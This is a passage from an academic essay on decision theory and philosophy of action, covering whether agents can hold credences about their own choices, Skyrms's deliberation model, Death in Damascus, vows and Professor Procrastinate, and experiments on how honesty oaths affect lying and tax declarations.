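Liu and Price give another explanation of what is special about the agent's position. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally looks out of the window instead of examining her own mind. Richard Moran calls this feature of first-person thought "transparency" and extends it to action. Someone who wonders what she is about to do normally thinks about what would be best to do. She learns what she will do by deciding, and ends up knowing more about her act than anyone else does. According to Liu and Price, deliberation crowds out only the other way of finding out, which is to study herself as she would study a stranger.

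They also think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so an agent who is leaning towards an act has a credence in it, while Levi's side counts the same leaning as an intention. This is a plausible account of Joyce and Levi's disagreement, but it doesn't fully answer Hájek, who thinks that an agent's track record is still evidence for her while she is deliberating.

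### Betting on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi also argue from the idea that a person's bets reveal her credences. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains, and Ana would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, which on this view is her credence that it will rain.

When an agent bets on her own act, however, her willingness to bet depends on the profit and not on the ratio of price to prize. Rabinowicz explains this point of Spohn's with an example. Suppose act A is worth 4 less to the agent than act B. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A brings a profit of 5, so she gains by buying it and doing A. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio, but the profit is only 2, so she should not buy it. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and hence no credence for it.

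Levi reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and is offered a ticket that pays a prize if she chooses a. She would pay any price up to the full prize, because she can buy the ticket and then choose a. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she won't choose b, and b is no longer an option for her in Levi's sense. The same would happen to every option that the principles of rational choice rule out, so the principles would have nothing left to exclude. Levi gives up act credences to avoid this result.

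According to Hájek, the mistake is to identify credences with betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he expects that a chance to win a million dollars by doing so would keep him awake worrying until five in the morning. The bet changes the probability it was meant to measure, and so does a bet on one's own choice. He also objects to several steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may still be deliberating to find out which option is rational. And someone who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

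One version of the betting argument does not assume that the agent is certain of her own rationality. Rabinowicz objects that this version would also rule out credences about later acts, which Levi wants to keep. If Ana bets today that she will do something next month, the bet gives her a reason to do it. We could remove that reason by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but then it is tempting to imagine the same for bets on present acts. A defender of the argument can reply that when she chooses the act and the bet at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing as far as it goes, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates.

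Rabinowicz does describe one arrangement that could reveal an agent's credence about her own act. She agrees to trade a ticket on the act at a set price without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell, so the agreement gives her no motive either way. Suppose Ana's credence that she will swear is 0.2 and the ticket pays 10 if she does. She would expect to lose 1 if she had to buy at a price of 3 or sell at a price of 1. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept it only at a price of 2, which reveals her credence of 0.2. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever know so little about which side of a bet they will have to take.

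In his reply, Levi points out that the agent in his example controls both the bet and the act, so she has no reason to doubt that she will do what she bet on. He concedes that act credences are not incoherent in themselves, but maintains that they can't serve as betting rates or be used to calculate expected utilities. An agent may have them, he says, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon". The remaining dispute is about whether act credences have any function.

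### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn thought an agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts, because she chooses the act she likes best, whatever its probability. This fits Ana's choice between 80 and 30, which doesn't involve p.

Hájek replies that some decision theories do need act credences. Jeffrey's does if its conditional probabilities are defined as ratios, but Hájek prefers not to define them that way, so this example gives his reply little support. Causal decision theory is a better example. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) uses the version with dependency hypotheses. Its formula contains no act credence, but if an act is correlated with the hypotheses, an agent who has no credence in the act has no credences in the hypotheses either.

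This can affect what she should do. If oaths work only on the sort of person who swears them, the causal gain from swearing is, as before, 10 points when p is 0.2 and 45 when p is 0.9. If the embarrassment of swearing would take away 20 points, causal decision theory implies that Ana should swear when p is 0.9 but not when it is 0.2. Without a value for p, the theory does not determine whether she should swear.

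Levi would count this against causal decision theory. He thinks his thesis undermines both that theory and Jeffrey's. He also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because setting it up requires probabilities for the predictor's forecasts, and these fix probabilities for the agent's choice. His position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the two theories disagree about a real question would have to give up that belief to accept his thesis.

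An agent could also have credences about her own acts even if those credences had no use. Hájek borrows an example from Edward Elliott. On the orthodox theory, an agent's preferences about events she can't affect make no difference to what she should choose, but nobody concludes that she lacks those preferences. Game theorists do use act credences. In the standard account of correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on a shared signal, each player knows all the probabilities, including those of her own acts.

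Rabinowicz asks why an agent should discard a credence that does no harm, especially if she formed it on good evidence before she began to deliberate. It may even save her time, since she needn't spend long considering an option that looks unattractive and that she thinks she is very unlikely to choose.

Joyce allows beliefs about one's own acts but says they can never justify an act. Liu and Price quote him as saying that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always fallacious. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that an agent's expectations about himself can reasonably play a part in his choice, even if he then has to either predict himself wrongly or act against his own preferences. For instance, someone who wants to do something out of character has to know what she would normally do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects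 a general ban on using self-prediction in deliberation, but argues that the standards an ideally strong-willed person would follow still have some authority over the rest of us. None of these positions supports concluding that Ana should swear because she probably will.

### Gaps in an agent's opinions

Hájek's positive argument against the thesis is that it leaves strange gaps in a person's credences. If Ana gives the oath a probability of 0.2 at breakfast and deliberates about it at seven in the evening, the thesis implies that her credence disappears at seven and comes back as 1 or 0 when she has decided. Yet she learned nothing at seven to explain this. The gaps also spread to propositions about other people. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no credence that she will worry. And if someone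 reads about a stranger's decision and forms a view about what the stranger will do, she has to drop it when she discovers that she is the stranger.

Liu and Price answer that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. She then hears new evidence and paces the garden thinking about it. A constable who reports at that point that she is 75% confident would mislead his superior, because she is between credences. The same is true of anyone who needs time to take in evidence, and deliberating about an act also takes time.

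The comparison works less well for another of Hájek's cases. Someone is weighing two job offers when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. She thinks it over, finds that she is now more likely to accept that offer, and goes on deliberating. Unlike Miss Marple, she has taken in the news, and her opinion has clearly changed. Liu and Price could call this change a strengthening of a partial intention, but then the dispute is about little more than the word "credence".

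Ana can in any case avoid the problem by taking p from the forecast she made before she began to deliberate. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts such forecasts. The gain from swearing is then a gain over what she expected when she made the forecast.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms developed a theory in which deliberation consists largely of revising act credences. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with some credence in each of her options. She works out what the options are worth and raises her credence in those that are better than her present state of indecision. She repeats this until her credence in one of them is practically 1.

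The worth of her indecision is the status quo value, which is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by her credences that she will perform them. It is the averaging that gave Ana's baseline:

Status quo value = Σ Cr(A) × U(A)

Skyrms's best-known rule for revising the credences comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on games. Call the amount by which an act's expected utility exceeds the status quo value its excess, and let the excess be zero for any act that is no better than the status quo. Then

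New Cr(A) = (k × Cr(A) + excess of A) / (k + sum of all the excesses)

where k is a positive number that measures the agent's caution. The larger it is, the less she moves at each step.

Suppose one act is worth 10 and another 4, the agent's credence in each is 0.5, and k is 1. The status quo value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The better act has an excess of 3 and the worse act has none. Her new credence in the better act is (0.5 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.875, which raises the status quo value to 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 4 = 9.25. Two more steps raise her credence in the better act to about 0.93 and then 0.95. If k were 10, the first step would raise her credence only to about 0.62 and the status quo value to about 7.7.

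The average rose from 7 to 9.25 because the agent became more inclined towards the better act. The acts are still worth 10 and 4, so she did not get something for nothing, though it looks that way, as it did when Ana swore. The average can never exceed the 10 the agent would get by simply performing the better act. The model also assumes that her credences follow her inclinations. If she wrote down 0.875 but was still equally inclined to do either act, her prospects would still be worth 7.

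Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a case in which an agent controls her credence about something without controlling the thing itself. Two boxes contain the same amount of money. Yesterday, a reliable predictor put $100 in each if he expected her to take the left box, and $10 in each if he expected her to take the right one. If she is certain the predictor was right, the causal expected utility of taking either box is 100 × Cr(left) + 10 × Cr(right). This is 55 when her credences are even and 91 when she is 90% confident of taking the left box. Becoming more confident that she will take the left box therefore raises the expected utility of both acts by 36 without changing the amount of money in either box.

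According to evidential decision theory, she should take the left box, since that would be better news. Gallow, who defends causal decision theory, says she has no reason to prefer either box. As she wavers, the amount of money she expects rises and falls with her inclination, which gives her the illusion of controlling how much is there. She would have reason to take the left box if she cared about feeling hopeful before opening it, but she cares only about the money.

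### Death in Damascus

In the examples so far, an act never becomes worse relative to its alternative as the agent grows more confident of performing it. Gibbard and Harper introduced a case where this does happen, based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the version decision theorists use, Death's appointment book is based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be.

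Suppose surviving has utility 100, dying has utility 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces utility by 10. Suppose also that the man is certain the prediction is correct. Then his credence q that he will go to Aleppo is also his credence that Death is already due there. The causal expected utility of going to Aleppo is 100 × (1 − q) − 10, and that of staying in Damascus is 100 × q. As he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo, the expected utility of going falls and that of staying rises.

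If q is 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 90, so he starts to think he will stay. The utilities are larger here, so I set k at 100. Skyrms's rule then takes q from 0.9 to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.46, and it settles at 0.45, where both cities are worth 45 and he has no reason to lean further either way. If he were less cautious, with k at 1, q would never settle, going from 0.9 to 0.01, then up to 0.99 and back down to 0.01.

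Rabinowicz counts this kind of feedback as a reason to accept act credences, because without them it is hard to describe what the man is going through. The man also can't improve his prospects by making an act more probable, since each city gets worse as he becomes more confident of going there. Ana's 80 and 30, by contrast, stay the same however confident she is that she will swear.

He is certain that he will die, so the 45 doesn't mean he has a 45% chance of surviving. The evidential expected utilities are 0 for Damascus and −10 for Aleppo. The causal figure is higher because he doesn't know where Death is due, and going to either city would save him if Death were due in the other. Unlike a coin toss whose result Death couldn't foresee, his divided credences give him no real chance of living, because Death has foreseen where he will end up.

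The man still has to be in one city tomorrow, and philosophers disagree about how the mixture should guide his choice. Frank Arntzenius regards the mixture as the decision. On his view, rational deliberation ends when the credences stop changing, even if they are far from 0 and 1. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, requires only that an agent maximise causal expected utility with credences that reflect all her available evidence about what her acts would cause. At 0.45 the cities have equal expected utility, so by this standard the man may go to either. As soon as he sets off for Aleppo he will be sure that Death is there and wish he had stayed, but Joyce holds that an agent can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret.

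## What to believe and choose when one may not keep one's word

The calculation assumes that when Ana swears to finish, she becomes 0.8 confident that she will. A real person who swears an oath needs grounds for that confidence, and one source is the record of people who swore similar oaths. Some philosophers think her reasons for doing what she swore to do are another. If they are right, an oath can justify far more confidence than an outside observer would have in her, and her expected utility would rise with that confidence.

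### A smoker's vow

In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) describes a smoker, here called Clara, who decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes and tells her family that she won't smoke again. She has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no track record of her own, no special incentive and ordinary willpower.

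If people who eventually quit typically needed nine attempts, one in nine of their attempts would succeed. People who never quit add only failures, so the rate over all attempts must be lower, say 0.1. If smokers who make no vow stop with probability 0.02, and Clara thought there was an even chance that she would make one, her credence that she would stop was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. Now that she has made the vow, it is 0.1.

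On the evidential view, her vow raises her credence by only 0.04. The 0.1 is already a rate among people who made such a vow, so having made one gives her no reason to go above it. Other evidence might, for example if she has kept every vow she ever made, is expecting a child, or has announced her decision on national television, as Charles de Gaulle did in a story Marušić retells.

Marušić thinks this is a problem for Clara. If she tells her family that she has decided to quit but will probably fail, they will doubt that she is serious. She means her decision to settle what she will do, but she hasn't settled it if she thinks she will probably do the opposite. She faces the same problem if she makes a promise. "I promise to stop" makes the same promise as "I will stop, I promise", which includes the assertion that she will stop. She can't sincerely assert that unless she believes it.

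Requiring less than full belief doesn't help much. Someone who is 0.66 confident that a friend's train will be on time can't sincerely assert that it will be, and Marušić sees no reason to require less of a bride who is 0.66 confident that she will stay married. Clara might instead decide only to try to quit smoking. Marušić answers that if trying means not smoking even when she badly wants to, it is as hard as quitting, and if it doesn't, she has decided on almost nothing.

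*Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef 2015) defends what responsible people typically do when they see a significant chance of failing, which is to promise to try instead of promising the act. This seems right for promises, because "I'll try" warns the other person to make other arrangements. But a smoker who decides privately has nobody to warn, so Marušić's dilemma still applies to her.

An evidentialist, who holds that beliefs should follow the evidence, can also conclude that Clara shouldn't seriously make the vow. According to Marušić, the philosopher David Velleman comes close to this view when he says that people may intend an act only if they have reason to believe they will do it if they intend to. This view has a serious drawback, because it would also count against promises to stay faithful or to quit smoking. People often break these promises, but *The Promising Puzzle* (2021)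 points out that they are among the most important ones anybody makes.

A simpler reply would be to deny that seriously deciding to do something requires believing that one will do it. Marušić's example is a smoker who has seriously decided to quit and moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section, which he thinks makes no sense if she expects to go on smoking. But moving the booking is easy and may help a little. If she badly wants to quit, she has good reason to move it even with a one-in-ten chance of success, so hope seems to be enough here.

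### Reaching a belief by deciding

Liu and Price take from Moran the idea that people learn what they will do by deciding. The idea is best known from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. In 1958, Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart also gave a version of the argument that people who claim to predict their own acts with certainty treat those acts as outside their control.

Marušić rejects the suggestion that Clara's poor odds don't matter because deciding to stop lets her know that she will. He compares decisions with calculations. Someone who works out a long sum correctly can know the answer without any evidence about her own skill. But if an equally good mathematician gets a different result, the first person no longer knows the answer, even if she was right. The failure rate likewise undermines Clara's supposed knowledge that she will stop. Marušić also objects that if she knew this,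 her doctor could know it too, just by learning that she had decided.

Velleman's account of self-fulfilling belief offers Clara more. He distinguishes accepting something to reflect the truth from accepting it to create the truth. Clara's confidence that she will stop smoking may itself raise her chance of stopping. Suppose she would keep her vow with probability 0.1 if she had no confidence in it, and full confidence would add 0.5, with partial confidence adding proportionally less. If her confidence starts at 0.1, her chance is 0.15. Once her confidence rises to 0.15, her chance is 0.175. Confidence and chance are equal at 0.2, and any greater confidence would overestimate her chance. Full confidence would be a mistake, since it would give her a chance of only 0.6.

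If confidence had a stronger effect, she could have more than one accurate estimate to choose from. Suppose smokers who are confident they will stop succeed nine times in ten and doubters one time in ten, and that confidence causes the difference rather than just being a sign of a milder addiction. Then 0.9 and 0.1 would each be an accurate estimate of her chance of stopping if she believed it. She couldn't choose between them on the evidence, and since she wants to stop, she might as well adopt 0.9.

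Marušić allows the belief even where confidence has no such effect. His test is whether quitting is up to Clara, meaning that in every relevant possible situation in which she fails, she fails because she stops trying. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, because she can do her best and still lose to stronger candidates. Since quitting is up to Clara, she should settle whether she will quit by asking whether quitting is worthwhile. If it is rational to make the vow, she should believe that she will keep it. Marušić (2013) makes the parallel claim about promises in *Promising against the Evidence*. The permission doesn't extend to Pascal's Wager, because God's existence isn't up to anybody.

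He gives no number for Clara's new credence, but his remarks about trains and weddings imply that 0.66 would be too low. Her vow would therefore raise her credence from 0.06 to somewhere near 1, while her doctor, who has the same information, should stay at 0.1.

This belief would be costly if Clara acted on it. Suppose an insurer offers her a policy that gains her 100 if she stays off cigarettes and loses her 50 if she doesn't, and the money is too little to help her stop. Out of a hundred people in her position who buy it, ten gain 100 and ninety lose 50, an average loss of 35. Perhaps she needs the belief in order to commit wholeheartedly to quitting, but she shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to buy the policy.

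A 2018 review of Marušić's later book, *From Outside of Ethics*, makes a related point. Marušić wants people to think about how difficult an act will be, meaning how much effort it will take, instead of how likely they are to fail. The reviewer replies that moving a heavy dresser is difficult even for someone who is sure she can do it. A gambler might accept that quitting is harder if he keeps going to the casino with his friends, and resolve to put in the extra effort, but he needs to hear that he will fail. Marušić does let people take an observer's view of themselves when they choose a strategy such as staying away from casinos. An oath is often such a strategy, so even on his view Clara may use the 0.1 when choosing between an oath and some other way of quitting.

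The same review questions his account of trust. On that account, if Clara is trustworthy, someone who trusts her may believe, as she does, that she will stop. But we find out whether a person is trustworthy by looking at her honesty and past conduct, and this is hard to tell apart from finding out whether she is reliable.

Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* argues that Clara can keep both her forecast and her decision, since different reasons bear on each. A woman may be certain that she will adopt a child, because a friend who knows her well says so, while she is still deciding whether to do it. This is not a problem for her because the forecast and the decision agree, whereas Clara's conflict and cannot both come true. In such cases, Hieronymi first recommends finding a way to make the good outcome likely, for instance with a side bet.

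Hieronymi also suggests that people may rely on their own decisions until something shows that they shouldn't, and that Clara might need weaker grounds for optimism than her bookmaker would. This could raise her estimate a little above 0.1, but Hieronymi gives no figure and concedes that Marušić's puzzle about serious decisions may still need an answer. In an expected-utility calculation, Clara should use 0.1 or whatever higher probability her confidence can bring about.

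### Professor Procrastinate

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, quote the 1986 passage in which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he said yes, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing would stop him from writing it. That would be the worst outcome, since the book might then get no review at all.

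Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting and never writing 0. If q is the probability that he writes the review once he has accepted, then

Expected utility of accepting = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q

Accepting is better than declining only if 10q is more than 5, so q has to exceed 0.5. Accepting is a way of giving his word, which makes q the keeping probability of his promise. With other values, the threshold is

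(declining − failing) / (succeeding − failing)

Starting on a plan can be worthwhile even when the chance of following through is very low. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, by Stephen White, describes a criminal called Green standing outside a police station. If he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without saying a word. He should go in anyway, because he loses little if he leaves and a confession matters so much.

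Suppose the professor's q is 0.3, and he could raise it to 0.6 by swearing an oath to a colleague. The oath doubles the expected utility of accepting, from 3 to 6. But he gains only 1, because without the oath he would have declined and got 5. An oath that raised q from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise the expected utility of accepting from 1 to 4, so he should still decline and would gain nothing. Sophisticated choosers, who act on forecasts of their later choices, can therefore gain much less from an oath than the change in their probability of keeping it suggests.

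### Actualism, possibilism and positions in between

Jackson and Pargetter concluded that the professor should decline. They were defending actualism, the view that an agent ought to choose the option that would turn out best given what she would in fact freely do afterwards. According to possibilism, an agent ought to do her part in the best course of action open to her, so the professor should accept and then write. White lists papers by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith, defending actualism in 1976 and possibilism in 1978.

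As philosophers usually state them, both views concern what the professor ought to do given all the facts, including facts about his future that he may not know, so neither involves q. If q were 0.9 but the professor would in fact never write, actualism implies that he ought to decline, although accepting would have the higher expected value. Jackson later recommended that agents who have to go by their evidence maximise expected value.

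The usual complaint about actualism is that it excuses people too easily. David Enoch, whom White quotes, imagines telling someone to save a drowning child and getting the answer "but I'm not gonna", which is no defence. White replies that what a person has most reason to do now can't depend on what she is willing to do now, or she could escape any duty by refusing it, but it can depend on what she would do next month. Actualists can add that the professor is still at fault, because he ought to accept and write, taken as one course of action. They then have to say that he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, which many people find hard to believe.

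Possibilism has the opposite defect. It says the professor ought to accept, but if he does, he won't write the review, so he gets 0 and the editor gets no review. A possibilist can reply that the advice was to accept and write, and nobody who follows it gets 0. She can add that if he isn't going to write, he has a second-best duty to decline. This seems right, but then a professor who knows he won't write will be guided in practice by the second-best duty.

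Douglas Portmore's view, securitism, lies between the two. According to White, it holds that whether someone ought to do something depends on whether she can ensure, through her present intentions and attitudes, that she will do it. The professor ought to accept if a firm decision today would guarantee the review, and decline if he would keep putting it off whatever he decided today. One objection is that this view requires the least of people with the worst self-control. A defender can answer that declining doesn't clear the professor of blame for his habits, and that once he has accepted, he could sit down and write on any given morning.

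### Treating one's own choices as facts

White's paper opens with a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White objects that the friend talks about his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide, and seems to disown it.

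White nevertheless denies that predicting your own act always means disowning it. Suppose it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. If you email her instead, you accept that no decision you make beforehand will reliably settle how you speak to her, but you don't deny that the cruel words would be yours. The friend with the windfall, by contrast, is more like a marathon runner who thinks of giving up as if it were losing the entry lottery.

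White contrasts the email with a less innocent case. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will make him popular. If his chance of staying quiet is small enough, telling now has the higher expected value, just as sending the email does. But telling the secret looks like a betrayal he has found an excuse for, while sending the email looks like responsible self-management. Schwenkler and Bierson call both cases hedging, because the agent treats her own irresolution as a reason for a choice that would be wrong if she were better at following through.

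White says the difference lies in the reasons for the second-best choice. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to prefer the email to a cruel call, and it doesn't conflict with the ideal, a kind call. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to tell now, but it would also be a reason to tell if he could keep the secret for ever, and in that case loyalty would outweigh it. White's rule is that reasons which the ideal course would override can't support the second-best one. Otherwise people could profit from their own faults. The rule does allow telling the secret early to prevent a later leak from ruining the friend's reputation.

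White's rule can change the threshold in the professor's case. Suppose 3 of the 5 points for declining come from the adequate review somebody else will write, and 2 from his free weekends. If he accepts, he loses the weekends whether he spends them writing or fretting. They would still be a reason to decline if he were reliable, but the value of his review would outweigh them, so White's rule excludes them. Declining then counts for only 3 under the rule, and accepting is better if q is above 0.3. If q is between 0.3 and 0.5, ordinary expected utility favours declining, but White's rule doesn't permit it.

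In another of White's cases, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the rule doesn't exclude her reason. White considers a further rule that would give priority to acts that support one's resolve, but he isn't sure it is needed. Comparing expected values may be enough. With a 0.9 chance of relapse, keeping the pack saves her $9 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw the pack away even if that raises her chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $10.

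Schwenkler and Bierson think White's rule excludes too much. In their example, Leanne's friend tells her a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. She has a chance to amuse people by telling it, which is worth, say, $5 to her. If her chance of lasting the night is below 0.25, telling now is the better bet, and it is hard to see anything wrong with doing so. But amusing people would also be a reason to tell if she could keep quiet, so the rule excludes it.

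They also object that people should judge their own weakness as they would anyone else's. A coward who is slightly less fit than the next candidate should be able to turn down a firefighting job for the sake of public safety. They argue that White's rule doesn't allow this, because the coward's lower fitness would make public safety a reason to decline even if he were brave. White could reply that only the danger due to cowardice counts, and not the danger due to lower fitness, but that wouldn't help with Leanne.

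### Counting the keeping probability before and after an oath

Schwenkler and Bierson draw their own explanation from Anscombe. "You can't move that, or the shelf will fall" gives a reason, which someone can weigh against others. "You can't castle, because you've moved your king" states a rule of chess, and a player who replies that castling would save her queen has misunderstood it. Anscombe called the second kind of consideration a logos. Logoi limit which acts a person may consider, or at least which acts she may consider for certain reasons. Promises, rights and rules all work this way, and Pierre goes wrong because he treats his friend's trust as one more good to weigh.

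If someone might not follow through on a plan, her reasons for choosing it are weaker, because the good outcome is less likely and a failed attempt may do harm. Someone who is afraid of flying may therefore decline an invitation to a distant wedding. Once she has promised to go, she can't back out on the grounds that she will probably lose her nerve and a nearer party sounds more fun. The promise rules out that kind of reason, but not every kind. A recovering gambler may break a promise to attend an anniversary party if it turns out to be in a Las Vegas casino and a relapse could ruin his family.

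The table applies the positions to the professor before he has accepted, with q at 0.4 and free weekends again making up 2 of the 5 points for declining.

| Position | How the keeping probability of 0.4 enters | What the professor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | In full: 4 for accepting, 5 for declining | Decline |
| Actualism | Only as evidence of what he would in fact do | Decline, if he would not write |
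| Possibilism | Not at all: 10 for accepting and writing, 5 for declining | Accept, and write |
| Securitism | As evidence of whether deciding now would ensure the review | Decline, if it would not |
| Marušić | Not in deciding whether to write, but it may guide the choice of means | Perhaps decline, unless he can make his promise credible |
| Hieronymi | In full, once he has looked for ways to raise it | Decline, if he finds none |
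| White | In full, but without the weekends: 4 for accepting, 3 for declining | Accept |
| Schwenkler and Bierson | In full, as long as he has no duty to write the review | Decline |

The last position has different consequences once he has accepted. If a more interesting project worth 6 to him comes along, he can't drop the review on the ground that finishing it has an expected utility of only 4. The same goes for an oath. A low probability of keeping it is a good reason not to swear it, but after swearing, that is a reason to take precautions, such as blocking the internet, and doesn't justify giving up.

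Schwenkler and Bierson extend this to rules that people make for themselves. An ex-smoker is about to meet an old smoking friend whose cigarettes are terrible. She expects to give in, so she considers bringing a better brand. This is sensible if she quit by weighing the pleasure of each cigarette against its harm, but if she quit by resolving not to smoke, she is confused about what she resolved. They also say that people who weigh each cigarette separately find it very easy to justify the next one. The probability that Clara keeps her vow therefore depends partly on whether she keeps recalculating after making it, and she should allow for that when she estimates the probability beforehand.

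## How far oaths and promises change behaviour

People who choose to swear an oath may already be more determined than those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the oath changes behaviour. Experimenters therefore choose at random whom to offer an oath. This puts about as many determined people in each group, so if the groups then behave differently by more than luck would explain, the offer caused the difference.

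People can still refuse to swear, so selection can again affect the comparison. In *Cooperation under oath*, Vaz and Shogren (2023) had online workers play a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players received $5.50 if both cooperated and $3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, she got $0.50 and the other got $8. Before explaining the game, the experimenters invited some players to swear to help others at all times. Among 79 players who received no invitation, 50.6% cooperated, compared with 62.2% of the 90 who swore.

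However, comparing the 90 swearers with the uninvited is unfair, because the uninvited include people who would have refused the oath, and only three of the ten who refused it cooperated. Among all 100 people invited, 59.0% cooperated, 8.4 points more than among the uninvited. If the invitation had no effect on those who refused, the whole rise came from the 90% who swore, so the oath raised their cooperation rate by an average of 8.4/0.9 = 9.3 points. The other 2.3 points of the gap between swearers and the uninvited were due to selection. The sample is too small for much confidence in these estimates, since a rise of 8.4 points or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

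The result was clearer when one player moved second and said in advance how she would answer each possible move. Among players invited to swear the oath, 66% would cooperate only if the first player did, compared with 41% of those not invited. The share who would defect whatever happened was 15% among the invited and 39% among the others. These players didn't have to guess what their opponents would do, so the oath can't have worked by making them more optimistic about others. Vaz and Shogren conclude that it changed what the players wanted. Players who knew that their opponent had sworn, but had not sworn themselves, behaved much as players did without an oath.

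Vaz and Shogren also tried an oath to tell the truth and conclude that it had no effect on cooperation. But in the simultaneous game, 58.6% of the people who took it cooperated, almost the same as the 59.0% of those invited to take the helping oath. The results of that game therefore give little reason to think the wording mattered.

Selection can be much stronger when people write their own promises. Vaz and Shogren cite an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2016) in which people who freely wrote promises cooperated more, but only because cooperative people were the ones who wrote them.

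### Lies and tax declarations

Another way to limit selection is to offer an oath that almost everyone accepts. In Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), *Truth-telling under Oath*, an assistant met each person alone, handed over a form headed "solemn oath", and explained that signing was optional and wouldn't affect earnings. Signers promised to tell the truth throughout the experiment, which nobody had yet described to them. In the main sessions, 115 of 120 people signed, which leaves hardly any selection to correct for. But the results concern an oath that somebody else proposes, whereas Ana thought of her own.

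In the experiment, 240 people each saw a die roll and reported it to a partner, who used the report to guess the number. Each person did this four times, with different payoffs for lying. When the instructions used neutral language, people lied 34.2% of the time without the oath and 30.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the instructions called a false report a lie, the oath reduced lying by about a third, from 25.4% to 17.1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The abstract's claim that lying fell by half fits the combined effect of the oath and the blunter instructions, from 34.2% to 17.1%.

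Calling a lie a lie had about as much effect as the oath, which suggests that an oath may work partly by reminding people what they are doing. But in the neutral version, people who lied under oath took longer, typically 37 seconds compared with 31. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that these people knew they were lying and felt the conflict, but thought the experiment allowed it.

Much of the same team ran two experiments on tax. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports the first, in which 129 people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to a wildlife charity. The share declaring everything they had earned was 25.4% without an oath and 50% with one. The share declaring between 10% and 90% of their income fell from 49.2% to 31.8%, while the share declaring less than 10% fell only from 20.6%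 to 16.7%. Partial declarers declared about the same proportion of their income with or without an oath.

Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that the oath makes partial liars fully honest but does not change full liars. In their view, partial liars are undecided about whether to lie, and the oath leads them to choose honesty. Two findings support this. Partial liars without an oath took a median of 85 seconds to decide, compared with 51 for people who declared almost nothing and 44 for people who declared almost everything. In the second experiment, 87 people declared the same income five times, and the partial liars were the ones who kept changing their answers.

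The claim about full liars is weaker. Nobody made the same declaration both with and without an oath, so the claim rests on comparing the share of full liars in each group. The percentages correspond to 13 of 63 people declaring almost nothing without an oath and 11 of 66 with one. With numbers this small, the oath could have lowered the share of near-total liars by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9.

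### Twenty-one oaths compared

A much larger trial suggests that some full liars do respond. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues randomly assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of 21 honesty oaths or to none. Participants played a similar tax game online, in which the tax went to the Red Cross. The paper was published in Nature Human Behaviour as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025).

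Without an oath, 31.3% of people under-reported their income and 9.4% declared none at all. The totals given by Zickfeld and colleagues imply averages of 24.8% and 7.0% across all the oaths. The share declaring nothing fell by about a quarter, and the share declaring only part of their income fell by a little under a fifth. Some people who would otherwise have declared nothing may have declared part of their income rather than all of it, but that is still a response to the oath.

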